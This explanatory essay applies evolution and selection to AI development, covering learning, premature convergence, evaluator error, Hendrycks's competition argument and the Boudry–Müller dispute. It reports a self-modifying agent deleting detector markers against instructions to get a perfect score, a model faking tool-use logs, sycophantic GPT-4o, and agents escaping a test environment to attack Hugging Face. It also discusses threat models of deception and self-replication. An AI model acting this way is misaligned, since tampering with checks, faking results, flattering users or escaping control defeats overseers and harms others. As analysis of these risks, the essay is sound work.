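Imada repeated the experiment with 1,024 organisms, each making 1,000 attempts. At the start, half of the genes were undecided, and the rest were split equally between present and absent. With these settings, about one organism in 1,800 should find the right combination in the first generation, compared with one in a million without learning.

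An organism with any wrong gene can never succeed. One with 10 correct genes and 10 undecided ones has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each attempt, or about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. If an eleventh gene is correct, each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, so the organism tends to succeed sooner and have more offspring, and selection favors that gene. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as giving value to an otherwise useless partial set of genes.

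The population with learning found the combination after producing far fewer than a million organisms. The population without learning never found it.

This helps software less than it helped Hinton and Nowlan's organisms. A thousand organisms making a thousand attempts each can use up to a million attempts in one generation, nearly enough to test every combination. Hinton and Nowlan argued that an animal can try something new with much less effort than it takes to produce a new animal. If trying something new takes a developer the same resources as producing a new system, testing all the combinations would do about as well here. Learning saves more when it can follow clues, as gradient descent does, than when it guesses at random.

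Learning can also weaken selection by hiding genetic differences. Once genes leave only a few connections to be set by learning, nearly every organism finds the right settings within a few attempts, so there is little pressure for genes to set those connections too. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork (1990) bred networks to recognise patterns and found that an intermediate amount of learning was best; the networks' genes evolved slowly with no learning or with too much.

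Hinton and Nowlan also acknowledge that the effect matters only where selection would otherwise have no fitness gradient to follow. Their organisms must recognise the right combination when they find it, so an AI system that can't tell success from failure during learning wouldn't benefit from it.

### Losing variety too soon

Strong selection can use up the variation it depends on. If a developer fills the whole population with copies of the best program, every later program descends from that one. The population then tends to settle on a design that small changes can't improve, even if a much better one exists elsewhere, a problem called premature convergence.

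In the circle-packing problem, for example, a program that arranges the circles in neat rows might get the best score early on. Moving any one circle would lower the score, while reaching a better, irregular arrangement might require moving ten at once. A search that had discarded all its irregular arrangements would have trouble finding the better one.

The archives and islands in evolutionary coding systems guard against this, and occasional exchanges let good ideas spread between islands.

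Another remedy is to reward novelty. In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where the most direct route towards the exit led into dead ends. Selecting the robots that finished closest to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting those that finished somewhere new solved it in 39. But rewarding novelty works less well when there are endless useless ways to be different, as with computer code.

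The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses another method to keep a promising line of agents, which is to judge each agent by its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a proof that, under certain assumptions, access to the true combined performance of all an agent's descendants would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's ideal Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that performance from the few descendants it has tested.

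In the Darwin Gödel Machine's 2025 run on SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, at steps 4 and 56 of 80, and the archive kept them. Those drops may have been due to chance, because with 60 tasks a child can easily score a few points below an equally good parent. The archive may therefore have kept good agents from being discarded over noisy scores, rather than helping the search get past a real decline in performance. AIDE² kept only its best agent and still improved, so an archive isn't always necessary.

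### An agent that removed the evidence

A perfectly consistent test can still reward the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its prompt was very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a record of tool use, although it hadn't used any tool. In one case, it invented a test run in which all six tests passed.

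To detect this, the researchers' software added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was faking tool use. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for not faking tool use and, if it earned that point, up to one more for using real tools throughout. The highest possible average was 2.

Over 150 steps, the search produced two promising agents. One scored 1.67 by improving how it recorded tool use and deleting text about tools that hadn't run. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It left the underlying fault in place and removed the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them.

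Selection by score would favor the second agent, and only people reading its code could see why that was a mistake. The researchers had hidden the checking functions while the agents modified themselves, which made cheating less common but did not prevent it.

Selecting agents on a narrow test can also make them weaker on other tasks, even when none of them cheat. When Zhang and colleagues evolved agents mainly on Python tasks, the agents did slightly better in Python than agents evolved on several languages, but worse in the other languages.

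### More search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao extend their model to cases where the evaluator is wrong. The bird example can illustrate the result, with the same starting conditions as before: most of the birds nest on the hill 40 per cent of the time, while one in 10,000 already nests there 60 per cent of the time, which is the best behavior.

Suppose the evaluator mistakenly rewards 55 per cent instead of 60. The learning birds would approach 55 at the same long-run rate as they would have approached 60, and testing more variants would get them there sooner. The evaluator's scores would improve steadily, but the birds would stop at 55 per cent, and further search would not get them to 60.

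Natural selection can still correct the error in this model because the weather, not the evaluator, determines which birds have offspring. The lineage at 60 per cent grows slightly faster and eventually takes over. The table applies Lo and Zhao's formulas to evaluators with different errors. The last column shows roughly how long the lineage at 60 per cent takes to become the majority.

| Share the evaluator rewards | Learning birds' final regret, relative to the start | Generations until the right lineage is the majority |
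|---|---|---|
| 90% | 384% | 30 |
| 50% | 25% | 460 |
| 55% | 6% | 1,800 |
| 59% | 0.3% | 44,000 |

Selection soon replaces learning birds that have a badly wrong evaluator, because it leaves them worse off than they were at the start. If the evaluator is nearly right, the lineages differ so little that correction takes thousands of generations. At one generation a week, 1,800 generations would take about 35 years.

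This delay does little damage in the model, because birds that are nearly right grow nearly as fast as they could. Small errors may do more damage in AI systems. A test that misses only one rare situation is nearly right, but a system that passes it could delete a company's records the first time that situation occurs.

The correction also depends on a lineage that behaves well from the start and never follows the faulty evaluator. It would fail if the evaluator decided which systems were copied, as an evaluator does in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

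### A slow check on fast learners

Branwen's essay argues more generally for this kind of correction, describing many systems as having two levels. The inner level learns quickly but may pursue the wrong goal, while the outer level is slow and wasteful but depends on real outcomes. For example, a company can set any internal targets it likes, but it goes bankrupt if it keeps losing money.

He asks the reader to imagine running a business when the only feedback is whether it eventually goes bankrupt. After billions of decisions, the owner gets one bit of information and can't tell which decisions were responsible. Nobody could learn to run a business efficiently this way. But the result is hard to fake, so it can remove businesses whose more detailed internal measures have gone wrong.

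His main example from AI is a 2018 system by Jaderberg and colleagues that learned to play capture the flag in a version of the computer game Quake. Each of 30 agents learned by reinforcement from events within the game, such as picking up a flag. These events were frequent enough to learn from, but an agent could collect many points and still lose the match. The researchers therefore added population-based training, which selected agents for winning matches and altered settings such as how much each event was worth to the agent.

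Selection could replace a set of internal rewards that trained agents to chase points instead of winning. Branwen suggests that without this outer level of selection, the agents might have settled on playing for themselves or on tactics that won early points but lost the match. He concludes that better planning and learning can reduce the need for selection, but can't remove it as long as the agents' internal goals differ from the real one.

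Lo and Zhao's result supports the claim that selection on real outcomes can correct a faulty inner goal, but it also shows why we can't count on this happening in time. Branwen himself notes that a failing company as large as Sears can take decades to go out of business.

Selection in the Quake system had an advantage over selection in Lo and Zhao's bird model because it could change the rewards that the agents learned from. One good change redirected all the fast learning that followed. In Lo and Zhao's model, the evaluator never changes, so selection has to replace the learners that the evaluator has misled. A developer who finds a faulty evaluator should therefore fix it and retrain the system rather than wait for selection to favor a better one.

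### Reality checks without a population

In these examples, the outer level compares behavior with real outcomes and chooses among members of a population. A single learner can make that comparison without choosing among members of a population.

Branwen mentions that selection has the same mathematical form as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. A variant's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis. The match is exact for the birds. After a wet generation, the ratio of birds at 60 per cent to birds at 55 per cent grows by a factor of 0.60/0.55. A forecaster comparing the hypothesis that 60 per cent of generations are wet with the hypothesis that 55 per cent are would multiply the odds by the same factor.

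The population needs 1,800 generations because the right lineage starts at odds of 1 to 10,000. A forecaster who began with even odds would typically reach 20 to 1 in favor of the right hypothesis after about 590 generations. A population divided equally between the two lineages would take just as long, so the forecaster does not learn more from the same evidence. But the forecaster could also measure the rainfall upstream every week, whereas selection acts only when the birds breed.

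In Branwen's own account, pain checks an individual's plans against reality. A person may have an excellent plan for running across hot sand, but she keeps feeling pain as it burns her feet, whatever she expected. The pain corrects her within seconds, without anyone else having to run across the sand and die.

Such a check has to be hard to switch off. Branwen describes attempts to make gloves and socks for people who couldn't feel pain, such as patients with leprosy, that warned them about dangerous heat or pressure. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the designers added electric shocks, some patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it on again. The agent that removed its markers evaded its check similarly.

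Tests against reality could therefore do most of what the outer level does without a population, if the system can't tamper with the tests and has to act on the results. People can enforce both conditions from outside the system. Lo and Zhao recommend independent evaluation and the power to reject unsafe changes, neither of which requires competing systems.

A population still offers some protection against mistakes that a single learner wouldn't survive, because members without the same flaw can continue after one ruins itself. For software, a backup provides much of this protection with fewer resources, since a developer can restore yesterday's version and change whatever went wrong. Neither can undo harm the system has already done to the outside world, so developers need to find the most dangerous mistakes in tests before they release the system.

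## Does competition among deployed AI systems select for greater intelligence?

Before an AI system goes on sale, its developer decides which variants to keep. Afterward, customers and competitors also help determine which variants survive. Hendrycks expects this competition to shape AI systems more than their developers' intentions do.

He argues that companies and armed forces gain from delegating work to AI systems that are cheaper and faster than people, and that those that hold back lose to rivals. People then supervise the systems less as months pass without a mistake. A company that once described every advertisement in detail might tell its AI to run the next campaign, and give it a bank account and the power to hire people. Other companies copy whichever systems get the best results.

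Suppose one company instructs its AI never to break the law and another instructs its AI not to get caught. The second system has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it will earn more whenever breaking the law is profitable. Hendrycks expects competition to favor deception, power-seeking and self-preservation for similar reasons. He calls these traits selfish, meaning that they help a system's information spread at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending to be, just as a parasitic fluke is when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

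Hendrycks's argument is mainly about how capable systems will behave, not what makes them capable. He expects more accurate and adaptable agents to spread, but he also lists being useful and only appearing useful as traits that could help a system spread. Customers who can't tell the difference will reward both.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems in a market can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Present-day language models come out differently on different dimensions:

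| Dimension | Clearly Darwinian | Language models today |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Exact, so variation comes from training and redesign |
| Line of inheritance | Eggs and sperm pass on genes, other cells don't | Developers copy stored parameters, not what a running copy picks up in conversation |
| Effect of small changes | Usually small | Usually small for parameters, often fatal for code |
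| Size of changes | Small | From light fine-tuning to a completely new design |
| Sources of inheritance | One or two parents | Many, including rivals' published methods |
| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Its traits, but also its owner's reach and marketing |
| Direction | None | Developers propose most changes and choose what to release |

Models look quite Darwinian in the second row and much less so in the last three. Shared methods are especially important. If a laboratory finds a better way to train models and its rivals copy it within months, every model improves, but the laboratory's own models don't displace the others. Boudry and Friederich say that selection becomes less effective when innovations spread between lineages in this way.

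They consider direction the most important dimension. Engineers can direct which variants appear and which survive, and control over survival matters more. Developers can rarely predict what a change to a network's parameters will do, so they have less control over variation than an aircraft designer has, but they still decide which models to release.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems with domesticated animals, whose owners control their reproduction. People bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from mating. This was selection, and it favored the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders produced fighting dogs, so domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe. An army could similarly breed lethal AI systems while fully controlling which ones it copied.

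Hendrycks mentions the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix but sets it aside because both meet the same conditions. Boudry and Friederich are right that he needs the distinction, since we can't predict which traits will spread without knowing who or what is selecting. Their own argument depends on people being able to recognise the traits they want, and a clever system might hide its selfishness from the people testing it. They answer that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

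### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues argued that AI may soon become "evolvable", meaning that its components, learning rules and conditions of use could themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They describe a breeder scenario, in which people control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which people lose that control. Müller and colleagues think evolvable AI could be one of the major transitions in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

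Rana and Singh turn the idea into five things to check in a deployed system:

- whether it can start new copies by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or parameters persist from one version to the next
- whether anything changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
- whether rewards, benchmarks, user engagement or sales favor some versions
- whether it can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or rented computers

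A coding agent on sale today can easily meet the last four conditions with its developer's help. Meeting the first would let it operate without the developer.

Müller and colleagues expect selection for intelligence mainly in the breeder scenario, because people want more intelligent systems. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that this worries them because, unlike the traits farmers bred for in animals, greater cognitive ability could make an AI system harder to control by helping it deceive people and escape.

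The ecosystem scenario doesn't depend on high intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates mammals even though it has no brain. Similarly, an AI system that copied itself efficiently could use up resources people need long before it matched human intelligence.

Experiments with digital organisms suggest that selection for survival can even favor simplicity. In Tierra, a simulated world that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The first program had 80 instructions. Parasites with only 45 soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbors' instead. Shorter programs took less time to copy, so losing an ability could be an advantage.

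Other environments reward more complicated behavior. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes a simulation in which agents under pressure to survive learned to gather resources over long distances. Rich senses and a large, stable environment were key to this. An open ecosystem of AI systems might therefore favor intelligence if finding money or computing power took planning, but if copying were easy, it might favor the systems that copied themselves fastest.

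### The dispute with Boudry

Boudry replied in a letter to the journal that published the paper, and Müller and colleagues answered the letter in July 2026. Boudry gives the longer version of his arguments in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

The first disagreement is about whether selecting for intelligence makes AI systems harder to control. Boudry points out that people have selected chess programs for skill for decades, and the programs are now far better than any human player but no harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't bring a desire to escape, but weaker evidence that control stays easy, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can write code and use the internet has many more ways to do harm.

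They also disagree about who selects the AI systems. Müller and colleagues object that anyone can copy and modify open-weight models (those with published parameters), so many users and competitors select among them, as in an ecosystem. Even if the original developer selects for obedience, a social media platform may select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to attack computers.

Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but by many breeders without a central programme, as with medieval crops and dogs. He expects people with different wishes to select for different traits in AI, which makes it less likely that one selfish type will win everywhere. He accepts that these breeders may produce harmful systems, just as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes. If he is right, the variety in what people select for also makes it less likely that selection will increase general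 intelligence overall.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behavior. If a system fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of missing the fault. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genes. But a breeder sells a few puppies, while a popular model might perform 100 million tasks a day. At that rate, the fault would cause about 1,000 disasters daily.

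Müller and colleagues also argue that deceptive systems could gain influence over people, and eventually the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry disagrees. He thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories as their training text suggests. He argues that a deployed model gains nothing from deception, since deceiving people doesn't affect its future copies, and that developers retrain models that behave badly.

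He is right that deception in a test isn't evidence of evolution. Evolution would require deceptive models to leave more copies than honest ones, and their successors to inherit the tendency. But he goes too far in saying that nothing about a model's future depends on misleading people. If a developer keeps the versions users rate most highly, a model may well survive because it flatters them.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about how close the danger is. They had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry notes that people chose the benchmarks that decided which agents reproduced. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, and that such copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

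A reader of Boudry's second essay raised a more recent case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. This was a serious loss of control, but it would count as evolution only if some agents had left more copies than others because of traits the copies inherited.

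Müller and colleagues asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while people have controlled AI from the start. According to the reply, he misunderstood the comparison, which was about acting before a known danger becomes a disaster. The reply also invokes the precautionary principle, that uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable measures against serious harm. Boudry answered that excessive caution can cause harm too, as when countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots even though COVID-19 caused far more of them.

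Both sides nonetheless want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and they agree that trying to wipe them out would favor the ones best at evading control. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, without a permanent winner. Such a race would reward skill at hiding and copying, which may or may not go along with general intelligence. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to antibiotics without becoming more intelligent.

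### What customers select

For now, AI systems spread mostly because people choose them, and business customers seem to care a lot about capability. Menlo Ventures, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* and concluded that performance mattered more to them than price. Over the previous year, 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, 11 per cent had switched suppliers, and 23 per cent had done neither.

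*State of AI*, a 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also found that price was only weakly related to use. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This doesn't show what would happen if a company cut its price, because cheap and expensive models differ in other ways. The study found that role-play made up about half of the use of open-weight models. Someone who wants an entertaining character may care more about its style than its ability to reason.

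User approval can diverge more clearly from ability. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch, so it was literally selecting among models by the votes they received.

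In the same month, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the new version because users in a trial liked it. It withdrew the update within days, after complaints. The episode supports both sides of the dispute over deception, because user approval first favored a misleading trait and OpenAI then selected against it.

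Customers can also stay attached to an older model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the old model's warmth, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers. In early 2026, OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it retired the model from ChatGPT that February. Users may have switched because the newer models were more capable, but GPT-5 and its successors were also the default.

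A product's distribution can matter more than its quality for a long time. In May 2025, a month after the disappointing launch of Llama 4, Meta said its assistant had a billion monthly users. The assistant was already inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so people didn't have to seek it out. Internet Explorer declined even though Microsoft had prevented users from removing it and some websites required it, which suggests that this advantage has limits.

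Among models that other developers build on, ease of copying matters even more. A developer can't download and modify a model whose owner keeps its parameters secret, however intelligent it is. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models in many sizes, including ones small enough for a laptop, and said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of them. The most capable models at the time were mostly closed and had no such derivatives, although developers could train other models on their answers. Selection on Hugging Face therefore favors models that are good enough, free and convenient.

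Capability helps a model survive in the market, especially when businesses are paying. But most customers in the Menlo survey who changed models stayed with the same supplier. Suppose two companies each have half the customers, and their models score 60 and 70 on a test. If a tenth of the weaker company's customers move to the stronger one, the average customer's score rises from 65 to 65.5. If both companies then release new models that score 10 points more, the average rises to 75.5. Selection between the companies added half a point of that increase, and training and design added the other 10.

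Competition probably also encouraged the companies to make those better models. This effect is important, but it works by giving people a reason to invest in learning and engineering. A government with no commercial rivals could fund the same work.

### Selection that nobody can switch off

Some writers go further than Hendrycks and claim that nobody can prevent selection among AI systems. Choosing gradient descent over an evolutionary algorithm doesn't remove evolution from the world. Any code whose effects help it persist or spread will tend to become more common, where "code" includes the physical design of chips and machines as well as software. Even if a single AI controlled everything, selection could act on differences between its many parts in data centres, factories and power plants.

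On this view, learning inside AI systems would keep supplying useful new variants, so evolution among the systems wouldn't be slow or stupid. Its defenders expect the parts that survive to be those that serve the needs of machines, which could be deadly for living things.

Selection among deployed AI systems is plausible in the weak sense that some variants of almost anything last longer than others. How much this matters depends on how long the differences persist. If an altered copy of a program spreads 1 per cent faster per day than the original, it takes about 70 days to double in number relative to the original. An operator who compares every copy with a protected master version each night and restores the altered ones will remove the variant long before then. This works only if the checks are reliable and cover everything that can vary, which would be much harder to achieve for a worldwide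 network of factories than for one program.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems outside human control might not evolve blindly either. A system that understood its own situation could decide which successors to build, as its developers do now. Selection of some kind would still occur, but the system would guide it with foresight.

Even if selection is unavoidable, it may not be necessary for superintelligence. Defenders of the view that selection is unavoidable acknowledge that evolution has no consistent goal and favors whatever persists, which needn't be intelligent. Bacteria, for example, have persisted for billions of years without intelligence. These defenders also say that learning inside AI systems keeps evolution from being stupid, so in their account the intelligence comes from learning rather than from selection.

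Hendrycks's paper contains a counterexample to the stronger claim, though he uses it for another purpose. In his optimistic story, an imaginary laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm that learns any task at least as well as a person, and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a rival. Hendrycks considers this highly improbable because he expects many competing systems, but he doesn't argue that the algorithm would be impossible without them. To show that competition is necessary, someone would have to identify an ability that OpenMind could never give its system through training and design, even with unlimited time and computing power.
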